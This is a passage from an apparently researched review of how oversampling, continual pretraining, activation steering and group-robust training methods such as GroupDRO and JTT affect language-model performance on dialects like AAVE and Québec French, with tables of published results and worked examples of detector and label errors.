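The first fraction is the loss due to limited capacity, which grows with the number of languages. The second is the loss due to limited data, which falls slightly as languages are added because training on one language helps with others. Going from K languages to 4K raises the capacity term by about 16%. The published results imply that a is about 0.45, so making the model ten times larger cuts both the capacity term and the extra loss from adding languages by nearly two-thirds.

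Longpre and colleagues estimate that a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much training text in total to serve four times as many languages without increasing the loss on any of them. Each language then needs 32% less text than before. These figures assume that every language has enough text to avoid repetition, but the smallest languages don't.

### From languages to dialects

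All these studies compare languages, so applying their findings to dialects is an inference. A dialect usually shares its script and most of its vocabulary with the standard variety. Transfer is strongest between similar languages, so it should be stronger between a dialect and its standard variety than between most pairs of languages. Indonesian and Malay are perhaps the closest comparison, because linguists often treat them as two standard forms of one language.

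Stronger transfer should make oversampling a dialect less harmful to speakers of the standard variety, because dialect text also teaches the model much of what it needs for standard text. It should also make oversampling less useful to dialect speakers. The table assumes a corpus with 99 billion tokens of standard text and 1 billion of dialect, and a developer who trains on 100 billion tokens. It uses the effective-data formula with λ = 0.1 and two assumed values for how much a standard token contributes to learning the dialect.

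| τ | Passes through the dialect | Effective dialect data, weight 0.05 | Effective dialect data, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.0 billion | 50.5 billion |
| 1.43 | 3.9 | 8.3 billion | 51.6 billion |
| 3.33 | 20.1 | 13.5 billion | 49.5 billion |

Strong oversampling more than doubles the dialect's effective data when transfer from standard text is weak. It slightly reduces the effective data when transfer is strong, because the standard text it displaces would have contributed more than another repeat of the same dialect text.

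The formula probably exaggerates how well standard text can replace dialect text. It treats the two as interchangeable at a fixed rate, but a model cannot learn words or constructions found only in the dialect from any amount of standard text. Oversampling may therefore help a model write in the dialect even when transfer is strong.

Foroutan and colleagues provide some evidence that having a closely related language matters most when a group's own text is scarce. They trained models on a set of mostly Slavic languages and varying amounts of English or Russian. English and Russian worked about equally well until either made up more than half of the data. Beyond that, when the other languages had little text of their own, Russian was slightly better. Many dialects also have little text of their own and a large, closely related standard variety.

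Dialects also avoid some of small languages' disadvantage in tokenization. *Equity with Efficiency* cites research in which GPT-4's tokenizer needed 11.7 times as many tokens for Burmese as for English. Yang found that tokenizers split AAVE into only slightly more pieces than Standard American English. A dialect with its own script or very different spelling wouldn't have this advantage.

However, similarity makes dialects harder to find in web text. Even distinct languages are often mislabelled. Chung and colleagues report that only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi in one version of mC4 were well-formed Marathi, while 50% were in other languages and 10% weren't language at all. To address this, they kept only documents whose language the software had identified with at least 95% confidence. The filter removed 6% of all documents, but 86% of those labelled Welsh and 84% of those labelled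 Luxembourgish. A similar filter for dialects might discard much genuine dialect text, because a short text often contains few features that distinguish it from the standard variety.

A dialect without its own label can end up with a smaller share of the training data when developers oversample small languages. If language-identification software classifies AAVE as English, the sampling method treats it as part of the largest group. Suppose 1% of the English text in the original 90/9/1 example is in AAVE. With proportional sampling, AAVE makes up 0.9% of the training data. At τ = 3.33, its share falls to 0.57% because English as a whole falls from 90% to 57%.

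## What happens when models are trained on more dialect data?

The multilingual results suggest that more dialect text should help dialect speakers with little harm to anyone else, but those studies varied languages, not dialects. Several studies from 2026 trained models on dialect data directly, and most found improvements on at least some dialect tests. The effect on performance in the standard variety ranged from nothing measurable to large losses on particular tasks.

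### A content filter with few dialect examples

Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test, using their machine-translated prompts to train a filter that flags requests for harmful images. The prompts are in SAE and five dialects: AAVE and Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. Every training set had about 4,150 prompts, and only the dialects' share changed. The table shows accuracy, averaged over ten runs with different random seeds, on the worst of 12 groups, one for each pairing of a variety with a correct label.

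| SAE share | Dialect prompts | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 68.2% | – | – |
| 99.5% | About 21 | 84.6% | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| 99% | About 42 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 98% | About 83 | 99.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Nearly all the dialect errors were harmless prompts that the filter flagged as harmful. An evenly balanced training set almost eliminated them, but so did a set with only 42 dialect prompts, or about eight per dialect.

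With 21 dialect prompts, balanced sampling raised worst-group accuracy by six points. If balanced sampling used the same number of training steps as ordinary training, it trained the filter on each prompt about 500 times, instead of three. Ordinary training on 42 different dialect prompts raised worst-group accuracy by 15 points. New prompts therefore helped more than repeating the old ones, as the theory predicts. GroupDRO, which used the same balanced batches, improved on balanced sampling by less than a point.

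With 21 dialect prompts, results varied widely between runs. Some runs failed badly and others didn't, and the standard deviation was 20 points for ordinary training and 17 for balanced sampling. If the runs are independent, the six-point benefit of balanced sampling has a standard error of about eight points, so it could easily be chance. The 15-point benefit of new prompts is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is less likely to be chance.

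Balanced sampling also raised mean accuracy from 97.7% to 98.7%, with no visible trade-off. But the mean counts all six varieties equally, so five-sixths of the test is in dialect. The published error rates imply that accuracy on SAE was already close to 100%, which left little room for oversampling to help or harm it. If 5% of users wrote in one of the dialects, balanced sampling would have raised overall accuracy from about 99.86% to 99.92%.

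The task was also unusually easy, because a filter could tell harmless prompts from harmful ones by style without learning much about harm. The harmless prompts began as photo captions, which a language model expanded into dense lists of photographic terms, while the harmful ones came from a separate benchmark. Eight examples per dialect may therefore be far too few for a filter that has to judge what real dialect speakers write.

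### When one kind of example is missing

A group can have plenty of data and still lack the examples that matter most. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers in a set of California eighth-grade science tests, but on the median question, fewer than 4% of their answers earned the top score. A scoring model trained on such data may associate top scores with the phrasing of fluent speakers.

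In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model widens the scoring gap between learners and other students. If human markers give the top score to 5% of learners and 20% of other students, while the model gives it to 4% and 20%, the model has widened the gap by one percentage point, from 15 to 16.

Researchers fine-tuned BERT on about 1,400 answers to each of five questions, then tried several ways of adding 20 top-scoring answers by learners. The table shows their results, averaged over the five questions.

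| Added answers | Amplification of the gap, in points | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 91.2% |
| Repeats of existing answers | 1.17 | 91.4% |
| Paraphrases of existing answers | 1.31 | 91.2% |
| New answers by real learners | 0.90 | 91.2% |
| Synthetic answers (BRIDGE) | 0.67 | 91.2% |

Repeating answers left the gap almost unchanged, while new answers reduced the amplification by about a quarter. The synthetic answers did better still. GPT-4o wrote them by rewriting the scientific content of another student's top-scoring answer in the style of a learner's answer. A second model then discarded rewrites that looked artificial. None of the methods measurably lowered overall accuracy.

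These effects were small and differed between questions. On one of the five questions, even new answers by real learners slightly increased the amplification. The measure is also flawed, because it falls whenever the model gives learners more top scores, even undeserved ones. Adding only top-scoring answers could teach the model to reward learners' phrasing regardless of the answer's quality. Since learners wrote only 14% of the answers, this mistake might barely change overall accuracy.

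Even so, the study shows a problem with weights that depend only on group size. Such weights would count every learner's answer more heavily, and most of those answers have low scores. This could strengthen the association between learners' phrasing and low scores instead of correcting it. A developer training a classifier on dialect text should check how many examples of each label the dialect has before oversampling all of it.

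### Québec French and the cost to reading comprehension

A general language model has many abilities, so it can improve at one task and get worse at another. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) tested this with continual pretraining, which is further next-word training of an existing model on new text. They trained each of nine models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on 30 million tokens of Québec French. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small number of added ones.

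CroissantLLM, a French and English model with 1.35 billion parameters, improved the most. The table shows its macro-F1 scores before and after training on formal or informal Québec text. The formal text came from literature, Wikipedia and news, and the informal text mostly from web forums and social media. Macro-F1 averages performance over the possible answers, so it penalises a model that neglects one of them.

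| Test | Before | After formal text | After informal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Québec expressions | 27.5% | 35.7% | 28.2% |
| Québec grammar | 89.2% | 89.9% | 88.5% |
| Standard French reading comprehension | 56.2% | 37.7% | 38.9% |
| Standard French film reviews | 50.4% | 56.6% | 60.0% |
| Standard French paraphrases | 35.5% | 41.0% | 40.7% |
| Standard French sentiment, mixed sources | 25.4% | 25.5% | 25.1% |

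In the expressions test, the model chooses the meaning of a regional idiom from ten options. Training on formal text raised the score on this test by 8.2 points but lowered reading comprehension by 18.5, the largest loss. The average over the four standard French tests hides this loss. It fell by only 1.7 points because the model improved on film reviews and paraphrases.

The comprehension score may have fallen because continual pretraining made the model favour "yes" or "no" regardless of the passage, rather than because it became much worse at reading. The test has only 178 questions, all yes-or-no. If "yes" were the right answer to 60% of them, a model that always said "yes" would have a macro-F1 of 37.5%, almost exactly the score after training. Such a bias would still fail users, but it would probably be easier to fix than a loss of comprehension.

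### Why the type of text mattered more than the amount

As the researchers replaced formal text with informal text, CroissantLLM's score on expressions fell from 35.7% with only formal text to 33.7% with an even mix and 28.2% with only informal text. Doubling the even mix to 60 million tokens raised the score by 0.1 points.

Most of the benefit came from literature. When the researchers replaced it in the full mixture with other Québec text, the score fell from 33.7% to 28.3%. Leaving out Wikipedia, which supplied twice as much text, made almost no difference. The literary works are old enough to be in the public domain, and the researchers suggest that these works contain more of the traditional expressions in the test.

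This explanation also limits what the result means for speakers, because someone who writes to a chatbot probably writes more like a forum user than a nineteenth-century novelist. Informal text might help a model understand that person's questions even if it doesn't teach the model traditional idioms. The study measured only idioms and grammar, so it can't rule this out.

Surprisingly, though, training on informal text lowered scores on regional expressions in eight of the nine models, by an average of 4.0 points across all nine. The same training raised scores on a matching test of standard French expressions in every model, by an average of 5.0 points. A developer who tested only standard expressions could conclude that the training had worked when the model had become worse at regional ones.

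Perplexity was misleading too. Without the literary text, the model's perplexity on new Québec text fell from 15.9 to 10.5, the best result of any mixture. Yet this mixture had nearly the lowest score on expressions. The researchers attribute the fall in perplexity to easier text. A model can therefore have low loss on dialect text, a common measure of success in multilingual studies, without understanding what is distinctive about the dialect.

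Of the nine models, CroissantLLM had the lowest initial score on Québec expressions and improved more than five times as much as any other.

| Model | Before | Change after formal text |
|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM 1.35B | 27.5% | +8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30.2% | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.5% | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 31.9% | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.7% | +1.4 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 33.0% | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.7% | +1.5 |
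| Llama-3.1 8B | 35.9% | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 39.1% | −2.2 |

The other eight models improved by an average of only 0.4 points, and the two with the highest initial scores got worse. Khan and colleagues conclude that developers should test a model's knowledge of a dialect before training it further. But they used the same LoRA settings for every model, which make fairly small changes to a model's behaviour. Larger models might benefit from more text or from training all their parameters.

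### When standard and dialect scores both fall

Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, trained all the parameters of three models on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from many countries. The text they selected covered 18 varieties of English, including those of India, Nigeria and Jamaica. They then fine-tuned the models to follow instructions, using ordinary prompts and responses.

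The table shows results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks in standard English, and VALUE, which puts such tasks into AAVE.

| Model | Test | Before | After continual pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLUE | 68.4% | 59.1% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | VALUE | 56.1% | 50.3% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GLUE | 52.9% | 46.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | VALUE | 43.2% | 38.8% | 43.8% |
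| Gemma-3-4B | GLUE | 62.8% | 50.6% | 50.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | VALUE | 52.8% | 42.3% | 43.7% |

Continual pretraining lowered both the standard and AAVE scores in all three models. AAVE scores fell by between four and eleven points, but standard scores fell further, so the gap between the two narrowed in every model. In Qwen, for example, it went from 12.3 points to 8.8. The training would therefore look successful if only the gap were measured.

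Instruction tuning recovered part of the loss. Qwen and Llama ended with higher AAVE scores than they started with but lower standard English scores, and Gemma ended lower on both. The table can't show how much the dialect text contributed to the final AAVE scores, because it includes no model that had the same instruction tuning without continual pretraining first. AAVE also wasn't one of the varieties the project set out to improve.

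Other results varied by model. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Qwen fell from 70.0% to 55.9% after continual pretraining, while Llama lost only about one point. Qwen recovered fully after further training on preferences between responses. Qwen and Llama got better at telling varieties of English apart, but Gemma's accuracy fell from 59.4% to 35.1%, then to 26.4% after instruction tuning.

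### Understanding a dialect and writing in it

Painter and colleagues found almost no dialect features in models' responses after continual pretraining on millions of tokens of regional English, or after ordinary instruction tuning. The features appeared only when the researchers fine-tuned the models on responses in a particular variety of English.

Two people familiar with each variety compared responses from Llama with and without this fine-tuning. Excluding ties, they judged the fine-tuned model's response more dialectal in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English. A rule-based program had written the training responses, so these judgements show that the dialect features were noticeable but not that they were authentic.

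The researchers also rewarded the models for using features from eWAVE, the grammar atlas described earlier. One algorithm produced the highest density of these features in all three models, but when a language-model judge compared Llama's responses under three algorithms, it rated that algorithm's the least dialectal. Human annotators didn't consistently prefer them to responses from simple fine-tuning. So using more dialect features didn't make the text more recognisable as the dialect.

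Oh and colleagues found that a model learned a related task well from a small part of the available data. Given a conversation, Qwen3-8B had to choose the reply in the right dialect from several versions. Its accuracy on one-turn conversations was 47% after training on 1.2% of the roughly 365,000 available examples and 93% after training on 10%.

The researchers built the training and test conversations around different words but generated both with the same process. On natural text from the International Corpus of English, training raised accuracy at identifying the dialect from 38.9% to 58.3%. That is still far below the 93% on generated conversations, where the task was the easier one of choosing a reply.

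Training on one dialect task could also harm another. Models trained to identify dialects got worse at choosing replies, by an average of 10.6 points, although models trained to choose replies got better at identifying dialects, by 16 to 20 points on one-turn conversations. The researchers suggest that a model can identify a dialect from a few obvious words, while choosing between replies requires finer comparisons.

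Training on more text by dialect speakers may not teach a model to write the way those speakers want it to. Oh and colleagues asked native speakers which grammatical features an assistant should use. Depending on the dialect, they rejected up to 90% of the features in the atlas, including many they considered normal for users. When other native speakers compared replies that used only the approved features with replies that imitated users, they preferred the approved style in 81% of comparisons and the imitation in 4%. A developer may therefore need two kinds of dialect data, one for understanding users and one for replying to them.

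### Steering a model without retraining it

Another approach changes how a model uses what it already knows. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs. The researchers took 7,000 pairs of tweets with the same meaning in AAVE and SAE, and averaged the difference between a model's hidden states for the two versions. This gives a direction $\hat v_l$ at each layer l. They then changed every hidden state h at four selected layers to

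$$h' = h + \beta w_l \hat v_l$$

where β sets the overall strength and $w_l$ gives more weight to layers with more influence on the model's choice of dialect.

Each of six models, with 14 billion to 70 billion parameters, was given the start of a tweet and chose between an AAVE and an SAE continuation. The table averages the results over the six models. Context-aware decoding, one of the alternatives, makes a model rely more on the preceding text.

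| Method | Chose AAVE after an AAVE opening | Chose SAE after an SAE opening |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38% | 84% |
| Context-aware decoding | 43% | 84% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 48% | 83% |
| Activation steering | 60% | 83% |

Steering produced more than twice the improvement that fine-tuning did, even though both methods used the same tweet pairs. It also made the models' sentiment classification more consistent. On average, they gave the AAVE and SAE versions of a tweet the same label 69% of the time before steering, 72% after fine-tuning and 77% after steering.

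Performance on SAE fell only slightly in most models. Perplexity on SAE rose by less than 5% in five models, but by 19% in Phi-3. Scores on two general benchmarks, one of broad knowledge and one of school mathematics, changed by at most 2.5 points. Three native speakers of AAVE from the research team compared continuations without knowing which came from the steered model. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the original in 10%.

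Steering still needs dialect data, since the 7,000 pairs determine the direction. It also changes which dialect a model prefers, which doesn't necessarily make its answers more accurate. The general benchmarks are in standard English, so the results don't show whether steering would reduce the accuracy gaps Yang found on AAVE reasoning problems.

### Training for equal treatment

A model can understand a dialect and still judge its speakers unfairly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each of the 2,019 pairs of tweets said the same thing in AAVE and SAE, but the models generally gave the SAE version better ratings.

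The researchers tried to correct this with counterfactual fine-tuning, which trains a model to give both versions the same rating. If Llama-3.1-8B had rated intelligence at 4 for the SAE version and 3 for the AAVE version, the target for both became 4. They measured the remaining bias by dividing the average difference between the two ratings by the standard deviation of those differences.

When the model rated tweets one at a time, the bias fell for about half of the traits and grew for others. The paper is inconsistent about intelligence and articulation, which its introduction lists among the traits that improved and its results section lists among those that got worse. When the model rated the two versions side by side, the bias fell for four traits and grew for eight.

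Training on equal numbers of AAVE and SAE tweets with identical targets wasn't enough to produce equal treatment. The targets came from ratings of single tweets, which may explain why training worked less well for direct comparisons. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes reduced the bias more than fine-tuning did, but the effect depended on the wording and varied between runs.

### Why only some studies found a trade-off

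The clearest losses on standard tests were in the Québec French study and *DiaLLM*. The content filter, the scoring models and most of the steered models lost little or nothing. This is partly because the researchers measured different things. Kim and colleagues tested one easy task on which SAE accuracy was already near its maximum, and Wang and colleagues added only 20 answers to about 1,400. The Québec study would also have found no loss if it had tested only grammar, film reviews and paraphrases, so a study with one or two standard tests can easily miss a loss in other abilities.

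The training methods also differed. Balanced sampling still drew about a sixth of each batch from SAE examples, so the filter kept training on them. The two language-model studies instead took already trained models and trained them further on only Québec French or only the international corpus. A model trained this way can lose earlier abilities because nothing in the new data maintains them, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The loss then comes from removing the original training mixture, as well as from any real conflict between the dialect and the standard variety.

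Khan and colleagues tested a remedy called replay, which mixes standard text back into the training data. They began with CroissantLLM and an even mix of formal and informal Québec text, then replaced part of that mix with standard French while keeping the total at 30 million tokens.

| Standard French share | Québec expressions | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.7% | 40.8% | 50.8% |
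| 10% | 33.9% | 45.8% | 47.7% |
| 25% | 33.7% | 48.1% | 45.4% |
| 50% | 33.7% | 50.1% | 43.1% |

Replacing half of the Québec text did not lower the score on regional expressions, and it recovered about 60% of the loss in reading comprehension. A mix of French and English worked as well as French alone at the 25% level, so ordinary pretraining text seems to have mattered more than standard French in particular. However, the score on film reviews fell as the share of standard text rose, perhaps because reviews are closer to the informal Québec text.

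For this model, much of the apparent conflict between Québec expressions and reading comprehension was avoidable. The remaining choice was between two standard French abilities, and the dialect score was no basis for preferring one mix over another.

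## What if group labels are missing or wrong?

Balanced sampling, GroupDRO and stratified test sets all depend on knowing which group each text belongs to. Developers rarely know this for dialects, because few users tell a chatbot which variety they speak and many switch between varieties, sometimes within a sentence. Someone who writes to friends in AAVE may write to an employer in SAE, so a label that is correct for the person can be wrong for the text.

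A user's race is an imperfect substitute for a dialect label, because many Black Americans don't speak AAVE and some people of other races do. Developers can also run a classifier on the text, as Deas and colleagues did to look for AAVE in pretraining data. These classifiers rely on distinctive words and grammar, so they tend to catch text with many of these features and miss messages like "what time does it open", which could come from a speaker of almost any dialect.

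### What a detector's errors do

Suppose 500 of 10,000 texts are in a dialect. A detector finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other texts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect texts | 400 | 100 |
| Standard texts | 475 | 9,025 |
| Dialect share | 46% | 1.1% |

More than half of the flagged texts are standard, because 5% of the large standard group is more texts than 80% of the small dialect group. If a developer fills half the training set with flagged text and half with unflagged text, about 23% of it will be dialect, not 50%. Even a training set made entirely of flagged text would be only 46% dialect.

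The errors also change who benefits. Each standard text wrongly flagged as dialect appears 5.7 times as often as it would under proportional sampling, while each of the 100 missed dialect texts appears about half as often. People whose writing shows few dialect features would therefore have less influence on the model than if the developer had not oversampled at all.

Reducing false flags raises the dialect share of the training set more than finding more dialect texts does. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of standard texts instead of 5%, the training set would be 41% dialect. If it still wrongly flagged 5% but found 95% of the dialect texts, the training set would be 25% dialect.

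Detector errors also shrink the measured gap in accuracy. Suppose the model scores 80% on standard texts and 70% on dialect ones, whether or not the detector flags them. It will score 75.4% on flagged texts and 79.9% on the rest, so a ten-point gap looks like 4.5 points. In general,

$$\text{measured gap} = (a - b) \times \text{true gap}$$

where a is the dialect share of the flagged texts and b is the dialect share of the others. Here a − b is 0.446, so a tester who knows both shares can divide by 0.446 to recover the ten points.

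That correction fails if the detector's errors are related to the model's. Suppose the model scores 80% on the dialect texts the detector misses, because they are close to the standard, and 67.5% on the dialect texts it catches. The true gap is still ten points, but the corrected estimate is 12.8. A gap can also appear where none exists. If the model scores 80% on both varieties overall but only 70% on the standard texts wrongly flagged as dialect, perhaps because they contain many typing errors, the measured gap is about six points.

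A detector is more useful for finding texts for people to check. Dialect speakers who read 500 flagged texts would find about 229 in the dialect. They would have to read almost 4,600 randomly chosen texts to find as many. They would still need to read some unflagged texts, because otherwise the collection would include only the dialect texts that the detector flags.

### Training on the texts with the highest loss

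Some methods need no group labels in training. If a dialect supplies 5% of the texts, its average loss can't exceed the average loss of the 5% of texts with the highest loss. Reducing the average loss of those highest-loss texts therefore lowers the maximum possible average loss for the dialect, even if nobody knows which texts are in it.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a smoother version of this idea. They minimise

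$$C\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(\ell - \eta)_+^2\right]} + \eta, \qquad C = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}} - 1\right)^2 + 1}$$

where ℓ is the loss on an example, η is a threshold, and $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The developer chooses $\alpha_{\min}$, the share of the data supplied by the smallest group to be protected. Training then has three steps:

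1. Pick a threshold η.
2. Train the model to minimise the average squared excess over η.
3. Calculate the full expression, and repeat with other thresholds to find the lowest value.

With η = 2, a text with a loss of 1.5 has no effect on training, and a text with a loss of 4 has twice the weight of a text with a loss of 3.

Hashimoto and colleagues were concerned that a hidden gap can grow, because users who get poor results may leave and the next model then has even less of their data. In one simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy, and users left at a rate equal to their group's error rate. With ordinary training, chance differences between the groups grew until one had almost disappeared after 500 rounds. The robust method kept accuracy for the minority at about 80%.

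They also tested the method on dialect, using simple autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets. Each of 1,000 crowd workers used one of the systems to copy tweets in AAVE or SAE, and the workers' answers were used to simulate how the user population would change over time. The robust method raised median satisfaction among AAVE users from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction with SAE fell slightly. However, the workers were copying other people's tweets, and the dialect labels came from estimates of whether the people who wrote the tweets were Black or white. The study therefore used race as a proxy for dialect, even though the training method used no labels.

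This method, like GroupDRO, can give too much weight to noisy text. If 5% of standard texts are full of typing errors, training may concentrate on those. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that noisy data make their bound much looser. They also advise against using the method for decisions such as loans or admissions, where the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

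### Training twice

In *Just Train Twice* (2021), Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues propose a simpler method, JTT. The developer trains a model briefly, lists the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model on a dataset that repeats each of those examples many times. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the benchmarks described earlier. The "highest-loss fraction" method recalculates at every step which examples have the highest loss and trains only on those.

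| Method | Waterbirds | Celebrity photographs | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Highest-loss fraction | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| GroupDRO, with group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and GroupDRO, but its average accuracy was 4.2 points below the best method's.

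The first model's errors include most of the worst group, along with many examples from other groups. On CivilComments, they included 97% of the worst group's comments, but only 8% of the errors came from that group. On MultiNLI, where JTT helped less, the figures were 67% and 2%. JTT can still work with so many errors from outside the worst group, partly because many of them come from other groups that ordinary training serves badly.

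Keeping the list fixed seems to help. Liu and colleagues got 77.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when they updated the list every ten epochs, and 88.6% when they updated it every 50. Replacing each listed photograph with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the specific photographs mattered much less than their groups.

### Using a small labelled set

A developer who can label a few hundred examples has other options. One is retraining only the last layer, as described earlier, on a small set with equal numbers from each group. This relies on the network having already learned useful features for every group during ordinary training, so that only the way the final layer combines them needs correcting.

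The labelled examples should be ones the network hasn't been trained on. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that held-out data work significantly better than reused training data. A network may have memorised its training examples, in which case they show little about which features work on new ones.

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, use the labelled examples to decide how much weight each unlabelled one should get. They first train a network on most of the unlabelled data and set the rest aside. Then they repeat these steps:

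1. Fit the final layer to the unlabelled examples that were set aside, using their current weights.
2. Measure each group's loss on the labelled set.
3. Estimate how a little more weight on each unlabelled example would change those losses.
4. Raise the weights of examples that would help, giving priority to the groups with the most errors.

The estimate in the third step is called the influence of example i:

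$$I_i = -\, g_{\text{target}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

Here $g_{\text{target}}$ is the gradient of the labelled group's loss, $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on the unlabelled example, and $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves. If the model had a single parameter, with $g_{\text{target}} = -2$, $g_i = -1$ and $H = 4$, the influence would be −0.5, so adding 0.01 to the example's weight would lower the group's loss by about 0.005. Calculating $H$ for a whole network would take a great deal of computation, so the method adjusts only the final layer.

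Qiao and colleagues report that their method's worst-group accuracy is one point higher on average than that of the best earlier method with the same number of group labels. The method is also attractive for dialects because it gives weight to any text that helps dialect speakers, including standard text, so nobody has to decide which unlabelled texts are in the dialect.

### When the answers are wrong

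A model's prediction can differ from a training example's answer because the model serves the example's group badly or because the answer is wrong. Methods that upweight hard examples upweight both kinds.

Suppose a first model misclassifies 40% of 500 dialect comments and 5% of 9,500 standard ones. If the annotators' answers are all correct, its list of errors has 675 comments, 30% of them in the dialect. Now suppose annotators gave the wrong answer for a random 10% of comments, and those mistakes did not affect what the model learned. The list grows to 1,540 comments. Of these, 61% have wrong answers and only 14% are in the dialect. If each listed comment appears 20 times in the second model's training data, wrong answers make up 48% of that data instead of 10%.

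In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested several methods after deliberately changing some answers in the training data. The table shows worst-group accuracy. AFR retrains the final layer with more weight on examples that the first model handled badly. POTER, the researchers' own method, ignores loss and gives more weight to training examples that resemble a small, correctly labelled reference set.

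| Method | Waterbirds, no wrong answers | Waterbirds, 30% wrong | CivilComments, no wrong answers | CivilComments, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 90.6% | 52.2% | 69.0% | 50.1% |
| JTT | 84.6% | 2.7% | – | – |
| AFR | 88.3% | 52.9% | 66.2% | 63.3% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 85.3% | 71.0% | 63.1% |

The JTT figures come from an earlier study whose settings may have differed, but they show how completely the method can fail. Even with correct group labels throughout, GroupDRO lost 38 points on Waterbirds.

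AFR held up much better on the text dataset. Jo and colleagues suggest that the setting that worked best on validation data gave hard examples little extra weight. The remaining weighting mostly balanced toxic and non-toxic comments, which doesn't depend on loss.

Wrong answers may be more common for dialect text than for standard text, since annotators who don't know a dialect can mistake a friendly phrase for an insult. In another test, Jo and colleagues changed answers only in the two smallest Waterbirds groups. The accuracy of a method that corrects each answer by looking at similar examples fell from 88.1% with 10% of those answers wrong to 7.5% with 60% wrong. When most of a small group's answers are wrong, the similar examples are mostly wrong too, so the method keeps the mistakes. POTER fell only from 90.0% to 78.3%, helped by its correctly labelled reference set. For dialect text,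 speakers of the dialect would have to check such a set.

### When the group labels are wrong

Errors in group labels usually do less damage, because the model still trains on the right answer for every example. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested balanced sampling and GroupDRO with up to half of the group labels wrong. Both methods worked less well once more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but still did better than ordinary training. This is partly because there were four groups, so labels that were right half the time still carried information. With only two groups, randomly swapping half the labels would remove all of that information.

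Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, found that the more group labels they swapped, the larger the gaps existing fairness methods left between groups. They also proved that if a model meets a fairness constraint for the labelled groups, it can violate the constraint for the true groups by at most the total variation distance between the labelled and true groups' data. The same reasoning can be applied to accuracy in the detector example, where the distance is 0.54. Even if a model were as accurate on flagged text as on all text, the bound would allow its accuracy on the dialect to be 54 percentage points lower.

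Random errors may also be a poor stand-in for a detector's mistakes. In *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026) compress large image datasets into small synthetic ones that represent each group equally. They tested the method with wrong group labels and with missing ones, which they filled in by clustering similar images and giving each cluster its most common known label. The table shows the largest accuracy gap, in percentage points, between groups on images with the same correct answer.

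| Group labels | Everyday objects | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 56 | 45 |
| All correct | 20 | 16 |
| 20% wrong at random | 31 | 28 |
| 50% wrong at random | 37 | 38 |
| 25% missing, filled in by clustering | 43 | 35 |
| 95% missing, filled in by clustering | 53 | 42 |

When a quarter of the labels were missing, at most a quarter could be wrong after they were filled in, yet the gap was larger than when 20% of labels were randomly wrong. This is likely because the mistakes were systematic. A minority image in a cluster of mostly majority images gets the majority's label, just as a dialect detector misses dialect text that resembles the standard variety.

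When 50% of the labels were randomly wrong, they contained no information about the groups, because both datasets have only two. The gap was still smaller than without labels, so some of the method's benefit must come from something other than knowing the groups.

### Choosing which groups to balance

Accurate labels don't help if they describe the wrong groups. Alloula and colleagues built datasets in which a shortcut predicted the right answer more reliably for one group than for another. In chest X-rays, for example, the shortcut was a pacemaker and the groups were men and women. In CivilComments, the shortcut was a mention of gender and the groups were comments that did or didn't mention religion. They tested the models on data where the shortcut no longer worked. The table shows averages for balanced sampling and GroupDRO.

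| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The groups with the gap | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
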